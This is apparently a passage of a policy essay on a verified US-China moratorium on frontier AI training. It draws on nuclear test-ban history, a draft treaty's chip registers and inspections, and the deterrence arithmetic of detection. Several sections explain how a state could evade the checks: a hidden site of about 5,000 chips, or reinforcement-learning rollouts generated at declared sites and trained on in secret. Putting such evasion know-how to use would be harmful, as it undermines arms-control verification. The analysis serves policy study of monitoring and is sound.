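Political support for the halt is now weaker. In October 2025 President Trump ordered tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary said days later that these would not involve nuclear explosions for the time being, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Says U.S. Will Resume Nuclear Testing*. In March 2026 a senior State Department official told senators that the government had not decided what a testing programme would look like. Republic World's *Top US Official Does Not Rule Out Resuming Underground Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2026) reports that he did not rule out underground explosions. The United States is not known to have exploded a nuclear device since the order. By October it was discussing reciprocal visits to nuclear sites with China, according to Atwood and Winkie's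 *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (2026).

American officials justify the order by accusing China of muffling a small nuclear test in an underground cavity on 22 June 2020, a method that closely resembles the "large hole" problem of 1959. *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests* (Tandon, 2026) reports that China calls the accusation a lie and that a Washington research institute found no conclusive evidence of an explosion. The international test-ban organisation detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test, but its monitors can only detect explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. That limit is a tenth of the five kilotons that the Geneva scientists discussed for underground tests, and governments are now arguing about explosions below it. On 30 September 2026 American scientists set off conventional explosives in a Nevada tunnel to get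 better at recognising muffled blasts (NNSA, 2026).

### How far the comparison with AI holds

A nuclear explosion shakes the ground, though experts may disagree about what the tremor shows. A training run produces no such signal, and the data centre that hosts it may also be serving ordinary customers. Outsiders would have to rely on records of chips, electricity use and access to the site. Training resembles the Soviet biological programme more than a nuclear test, because the equipment has lawful uses and only its purpose reveals a violation.

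A secret training run could therefore give a longer head start than the Soviet Union gained in 1961. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the United States noticed a Chinese run after four months and needed another two to assemble the chips, data and staff for its own. China would be six months ahead. If American laboratories had kept everything ready, they would still be four months behind, so readiness cannot replace detection. Visible readiness might also convince China that the United States was about to cheat.

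The comparison between warheads and AI models is weakest on how quickly they become obsolete. A warhead design tested in 1985 will destroy the same target whatever a rival tests today, so the laboratory directors can judge it against a fixed requirement. Officials could certify a frozen language model for translation or supply planning in much the same way, but a certificate for a cyber model might be worthless within months because opponents adapt quickly.

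The Soviet biological weapons programme is equally poor evidence that the armed forces could tolerate a rival's cheating on an AI training moratorium. The Pentagon could do without biological weapons because it had nuclear weapons, but it has no comparable substitute for a model that finds flaws in foreign networks.

Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, has argued that new American tests would help Russia and China catch up, because they would test too and have much more to learn. A mutual halt in training would similarly preserve the American lead in AI. But the American lead in nuclear testing rests on decades of tests. The lead in AI is only a few months, so one undetected training run could erase it.

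## A verified halt between the United States and China

Armed forces could accept a moratorium more easily if each side could check that the other had stopped training. Scher and colleagues have drafted a treaty for such a halt between the United States and China. Its checks would probably detect banned training in a very large data centre, but they are much less likely to detect it at a secret military site. Neither government has agreed to stop training, and the American government still says it has to stay ahead.

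### What the draft treaty requires

The draft treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, but this limit would have to change as methods improved. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes one in which governments would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limit. Scher and colleagues would let the head of their treaty's technical body change the limits immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. An intelligence agency could therefore suddenly need permission for training it had been free to do.

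Nobody can count a rival's training operations from outside, so the draft controls the chips that perform them. Each country would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s to a declared site and enter it in a register. The register would list the chips' location, type, number and, where possible, serial numbers, and the country would update it at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and approval. Owners could keep smaller clusters undeclared, because 16 H100s would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations.

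Inspectors would monitor the declared sites continuously. If the technical body decided it could not verify what a site was doing, the owner would have to switch the chips off. A military data centre that refused monitoring could therefore lose the use of models that the treaty otherwise allows.

If one country suspected a secret site in the other, it could request a challenge inspection. The host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. However, the council that approves these inspections would start with only two members, the United States and China, and both would have to agree. A cheater could therefore veto an inspection of its own site, though doing so would look suspicious. Soviet negotiators wanted a similar veto in the nuclear test talks. The Chemical Weapons Convention handles this better because its council can stop a challenge inspection only by a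 three-quarters vote, although no country is known to have requested such an inspection.

### What chip records and satellites could miss

Chip records are most reliable for new chips, because a few companies make nearly all of them and inspectors could follow each one from the factory. Inspectors could miss chips that were smuggled before the treaty began or made in a factory that China had not declared. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that at the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from rented data centres abroad and another 7% from smuggled chips, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. The US government has since tightened its rules on both.

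The rented chips would appear in another country's register, but the smuggled ones might not appear in any. If China had computing power equal to a million H100s, a figure chosen for illustration, 7% of it would equal 70,000 H100s. That would be enough to complete a training run the size of GPT-5's in about 11 days.

The table shows how long hidden chips at a single site would need to match the computation used to train GPT-5, which Epoch AI speculatively estimates at about 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It uses Scher and colleagues' assumptions about chip speed.

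| Hidden chips (in H100s) | Could intelligence agencies find the site? | Run the size of GPT-5's | Run ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Probably difficult | 20 years | 200 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 2 years | 20 years |
| 10,000 | Probably | 2½ months | 2 years |
| 100,000 | Yes | 1 week | 2½ months |

A cheater might find a site with about 5,000 chips the most attractive, because it could finish a GPT-5-sized run in five months and is small enough that nobody can be sure of finding it. GPT-5 was released in August 2025, so a cheater would need a larger run to beat the models of late 2026. But if secret research kept cutting the computation a run needs by a factor of three each year, after two years the run in the last column would need little more than GPT-5 did. Inspectors would find the treaty's limits on research harder to monitor than its limits on chips.

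Satellites and electricity records also work best for finding large sites. A hundred thousand H100s need roughly 140 megawatts, including cooling, and a building and power lines on that scale are hard to disguise. Five thousand need about 7 megawatts, which a cheater could hide inside a factory or supply with generators on a military base. When satellites find a data centre, its heat and power use show that the chips are running but reveal little about what they are doing.

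### What inspectors and informants could miss

To check that a data centre only runs finished models, inspectors could confirm that the cables between its chips were too slow for large training runs. Operators would also declare what their chips were doing, and the technical body would rerun some of the declared jobs to see whether the results matched.

Suppose 2% of the declared jobs are false entries that conceal training. If inspectors rerun 100 randomly chosen jobs, they have an 87% chance of picking at least one false entry (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). They would miss any jobs the operator left off the list, so they would also have to compare the list with the site's total electricity use.

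Reinforcement learning is harder to catch this way. Much of its computation goes into generating attempts at a task, which is inference. A cheater could generate the attempts at a declared site, copy the useful ones and train on them at a smaller secret site. Inspectors at the declared site would see a permitted model doing what looked like permitted work.

A challenge inspection might also come too late to prove what had happened. Within twenty-four hours, a country could stop a training run and delete the files, but it probably couldn't remove thousands of chips unnoticed, because the other country could watch the site and search departing vehicles. Inspectors might find a hall of undeclared chips, which would itself be a violation, but no record of their use.

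People who work on a secret project could reveal it. Scher and colleagues would offer them and their families asylum and cancel any secrecy agreements that stood in their way. The paper on DeepSeek-V3 lists 199 authors, so a secret project might need about 200 people. If each had a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one did so that year would be 63%.

That rate may be far too optimistic for a military programme. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, yet 17 years passed between the signing of the treaty and Pasechnik's defection. If each member of a 200-person project had a 1 in 100,000 chance of reporting it each year, the project's yearly chance of being reported would be 0.2%.

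Intelligence agencies could find what the inspectors missed by intercepting messages or recruiting an official. The draft forbids each country from interfering with the other's satellites and similar monitoring, and the technical body would have to share everything it learned with both governments. But an agency that discovered a secret site through a spy might withhold its evidence to avoid exposing the spy. Other governments would then have to decide whether to believe an accusation they could not check.

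These methods would work better together. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent approaches, from security features built into chips to whistleblower programmes. It concludes that governments could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI development, but warns that much of the technology still has to be built or tested under attack. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that chip features able to withstand tampering by a capable government would take two to five years. A halt that began next year would therefore depend mostly on human inspectors, cameras and slow cables.

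### Checking a military data centre without learning its secrets

Military data centres are the hardest to check because guards keep strangers out and staff expect severe punishment for talking. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that large secret government AI sites probably did not exist yet, but that governments might build them as they recognised that AI could increase their power. If they were right, an early treaty would leave fewer hidden sites to find.

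Inspectors know where a declared military site is, but they may not be allowed to see the data or the work there. Nuclear inspectors have solved a similar problem. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but permitted the SS-25, and the two were hard to tell apart from the outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a detector that distinguished them by the neutrons from their warheads, so inspectors could identify the missile without seeing how the warhead worked.

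Inspectors at a military data centre could use a sealed meter on the cables between groups of chips. The meter would show only whether traffic had stayed below an agreed limit. A sealed computer inside the building could repeat a sample of the declared jobs and report whether the results matched, without the secret reports in those jobs leaving the site. Inspectors could also count and scan incoming equipment at the gate to check for undeclared chips.

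Each side would have to trust these devices. The Pentagon would worry that a Chinese meter was recording secrets, and China would worry that an American one gave false readings. Britain and Norway began working on this problem for nuclear warheads in 2007, and built a detector that gave inspectors a yes or no instead of the measurements. For data centres, the United States and China could jointly build several identical meters, choose one at random for use and let both sides take the others apart to check them.

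Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no equivalent of the physical measurements that nuclear inspectors use. They are right about tests of whether a model will cause harm, because experts do not agree on how to interpret a model's weights. Detecting a large training run is easier, since inspectors can measure chips, cables and electricity. Their objection is therefore stronger against limits on how an army uses a finished model than against a halt on training.

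None of these devices would help with a military site that inspectors do not know about. Both countries would have to rely on chip records, satellites, informants and spies, all of which are weakest at finding a small site on a closed base. A verified halt could probably stop a rival from training on the scale of its largest commercial laboratories, but it could not assure either country that the other had no military base using a few thousand chips to develop a better model for cyberattacks.

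### How likely detection has to be

A treaty doesn't need perfect checks if the risk of getting caught is high enough to deter cheating. Let p be the chance of detection. Cheating does not pay if

p × penalty > (1 − p) × gain.

Suppose a country gains 10 from a successful secret run and loses 5 if it is caught. To deter cheating, 5p must exceed 10(1 − p), where p is the chance of detection, so p must be greater than two thirds. If other countries could raise the penalty to 20, for example by cutting off trade in chips, p would only need to be greater than one third.

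Several weak checks could together provide the necessary chance of detection. If each of five methods had a 20% chance of exposing a secret site, and they worked independently, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. But the methods are unlikely to be fully independent. Smuggled chips in a bunker could escape chip records, satellites and routine inspections all at once, and the two remaining methods would have a combined chance of only 36%.

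The gain from a secret run depends on what leaders believe about AI. On 20 November Trump repeated his view that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*. If winning is worth 100 and the penalty is still 5, the chance of detection must be above 95% to deter a secret run, and no proposed system of checks comes close to that. Scher and colleagues expect leaders to value the gain less once they understand that a secret superintelligence could also destroy the country that built it. If leaders valued a secret run at only 1, a chance of detection just above 17% would deter them.

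Armed forces are a difficult case even when leaders accept the danger of superintelligence. A general could oppose building it and still want a model slightly better than the rival's at finding software flaws. That model would give a real advantage and might seem to carry little of the risk that is supposed to deter cheating.

The penalty must also be believable. A government that expects only private complaints, like those the Soviet Union received over its biological weapons, will assume the penalty is low, however severe the punishments the treaty sets out.

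### How quickly detection has to come

The formula assumes that a cheater who gets caught loses the gain. If the cheater is caught only after finishing the new model, it may keep the model and accept the penalty. With a gain of 10 and a penalty of 5, cheating then brings a net gain of 5 even if detection is certain. The other side must therefore discover the violation, resume training and field a better model of its own before the cheater can use its advantage.

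Suppose China starts six months behind, and its secret programme works at half its usual pace because it has fewer chips. If the PLA needs another six months to field a model, China will reach the frozen American level after 6 / 0.5 + 6 = 18 months. Suppose also that the United States needs four months to train a better model after it discovers the cheating. The table shows how soon it would have to do so in order to field that model before China caught up:

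| Secret Chinese programme | Time China needs | Latest detection if the Pentagon fields in one month | Latest detection if the Pentagon fields in seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half pace, six months to field | 18 months | Month 13 | Month 7 |
| Full pace, six months to field | 12 months | Month 7 | Month 1 |
| Half pace, one month to field | 13 months | Month 8 | Month 2 |
| Full pace, one month to field | 7 months | Month 2 | Already too late |

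The last two rows are closer to a Chinese cyber unit's position. American cyber units can probably field models just as quickly, so they should have at least two months to detect a violation. For an ordinary office with a slow approval process, a secret Chinese programme could succeed before anyone noticed it, although the office would also lose less. If the United States missed the deadline, it would at first lose only its lead. It would fall behind if detection took even longer.

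A long halt would make the deadlines harder to meet. The four months for American training depend on companies still having the staff, code and chips for a frontier run. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last decades, and after ten years many of the engineers would have found other work. The chips would remain, because the treaty lets countries keep using them for inference, but they would help a cheater as much as an honest country trying to restart.

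China would have less time to respond than the United States. American companies start ahead, so an American cheater would not need to catch up first. If it trained a better model in four months and fielded it in one more, American forces would have a new advantage by the fifth month. China would still be six months behind the old level and could not match the new one in time, even if it discovered the run on the first day. Beijing would have to stop an American run before it finished, so it would have reason to want stricter inspections than Washington does. It might still resist inspections of its own sites, as Khrushchev did, because they could reveal how far behind China was.

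### Why a freeze would appeal more to Washington

Because a mutual freeze would preserve the American lead, it is attractive to Washington and suspect in Beijing.

In return, the draft treaty offers China a presumption of approval for AI chip sales between member countries, which would largely end American restrictions on selling chips to China. During a freeze, the PLA could use those chips to run existing models for more people. Sales of chipmaking machines would still need both countries' consent, so Washington could keep China dependent on foreign factories. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American technological lead among their plan's drawbacks, so they do not present the plan as a way to lock in American superiority.

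Chip access may matter less to Beijing than it seems. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few of the H200 chips they could already buy with a licence, because China is trying to build its own. But China's Commerce Ministry protested when Washington tightened its rules that month, so access still matters to Beijing.

Washington could also offer help with defence. China Books Review suggests letting a negotiated group of important Chinese firms use Mythos to test their own code, with Anthropic's engineers in control and a cap on the firms' usage. This would make the American lead less threatening to China.

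Many Americans might refuse to freeze a lead they think is too small. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead China's, and should therefore make that lead as large as possible. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large the lead would have to be, and nobody had a clear answer. Qian thinks fear of China makes any lead seem inadequate. Amodei's limit applies to slowing down while China continues, since a verified halt would not use up the lead. But if Qian is right, American officials would still want to widen the lead before agreeing to a halt, and might never agree to one.

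### Threatening sabotage instead of verifying

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a form of restraint that doesn't need a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they argue that a country racing for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The rivals might start with cyberattacks on the training run and, if those failed, attack the data centre. Fear of such attacks would deter each country from racing for dominance.

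Sabotage seems to avoid the problem of trust, because no country has to accept inspectors or believe a promise. It could also raise the penalty for cheating. If a country lost its main data centres over a secret training run, the penalty might be 40 instead of 5, and a 20% chance of detection would be enough to deter a gain of 10.

Sabotage requires knowing what to attack, an objection Jason Ross Arnold raises in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). A government could miss a dangerous project, or mistake a harmless one for a bid for dominance and attack it. Sabotage is therefore a poor substitute for verification in the hardest case, where a country can't find a military data centre and so can't attack it.

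The comparison with nuclear deterrence also has a weakness. Nuclear powers threaten to retaliate after an attack that everyone would notice. Here a government would have to strike first, in peacetime, because of what an AI model might soon be able to do. The threat would not deter leaders who doubted that a rival would risk war over a training run. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of the RAND Corporation question the comparison in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025).

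A cyberattack on a training run might achieve little, because developers regularly save copies of the model and could restart from the last one after repairing the damage. Destroying the data center would cause a longer delay, but it could also shut down models that hospitals, companies and armed forces were running on the same chips. For a military that depends on its fielded models, the threat of such an attack is more dangerous than a training moratorium.

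The threat may also be least stable when one country is well ahead. China Books Review argues that China's motive for sabotage grows the further behind it feels. A halt that kept China in second place could therefore preserve some of that motive, though an attack would be less urgent once American progress stopped.

Gathering chips in declared sites could support both verification and the threat of force. Scher and colleagues want countries to do this partly because the sites would be easier to disable if a country broke the treaty. The Pentagon might want to keep its chips dispersed for the same reason, since an enemy could also use a published list of data centres in wartime.

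### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The calls for a coordinated slowdown in 2026 went well beyond anything the two governments were discussing, and Beijing has reportedly rejected one. Anthropic's June essay *When AI builds itself* and an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" both raised the idea, and Amodei's September essay proposed global cooperation among other measures. On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that Trump and Xi should share a Nobel peace prize if they reached an AI deal, according to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026). He thought the deal would fit on one page, but Scher and colleagues' draft has more than a dozen articles and leaves many technical details for later.

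The two governments had very little earlier diplomacy on AI to build on. In 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that humans would always make the final decision to use nuclear weapons, but official talks on AI then lapsed. Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to restart them. American officials wanted a working group of technical experts with the authority to negotiate, but by September AI had become one item in a meeting about trade.

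At the September summit in Washington, the two countries established a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting serious incidents. The White House did not explain which incidents would count (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, soon ruled out any move towards "global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). His objection would apply to an international body with the power to switch off American chips.

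In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Comparing tests could make it easier for later negotiators to agree on what a dangerous model is. But the exchanges do not require either country to slow down, and the speech mentioned no limit on training.

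Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. The agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA. China's official news agency gave a vaguer account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), in which Xi said the countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

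TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance. Checking would probably be even harder than verifying a training halt, where inspectors can count chips, because an outsider can hardly tell whether an officer considered a strike or simply approved the computer's recommendation.

Bessent also made clear that the understanding would not slow the race. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he argues that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. This argument is close to the NSA's case for new models and directly opposes a one-sided pause. It is weaker against a verified halt, which would also stop Chinese models from improving. Bessent did not discuss such a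 halt.

Trump seems slightly more open to limits than his officials are. After the summit he said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", and he announced unspecified "joint guardrails". But he also rejected any rules that would destroy "trillions of dollars of value", and a training halt might destroy that much value at the companies that build frontier models.

The two presidents planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Florida in December. Even supporters of talks have modest expectations. *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, calls military AI the most promising subject for talks between the two countries, but warns that Beijing has a poor record of keeping its promises, including a 2015 agreement on cybersecurity. Scher and colleagues also propose building up to their treaty in stages, beginning with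 transparency and confidence-building. The incident channel could be a small first step, while a shared register of large data centres would test whether either country would reveal anything its armed forces wanted to hide.
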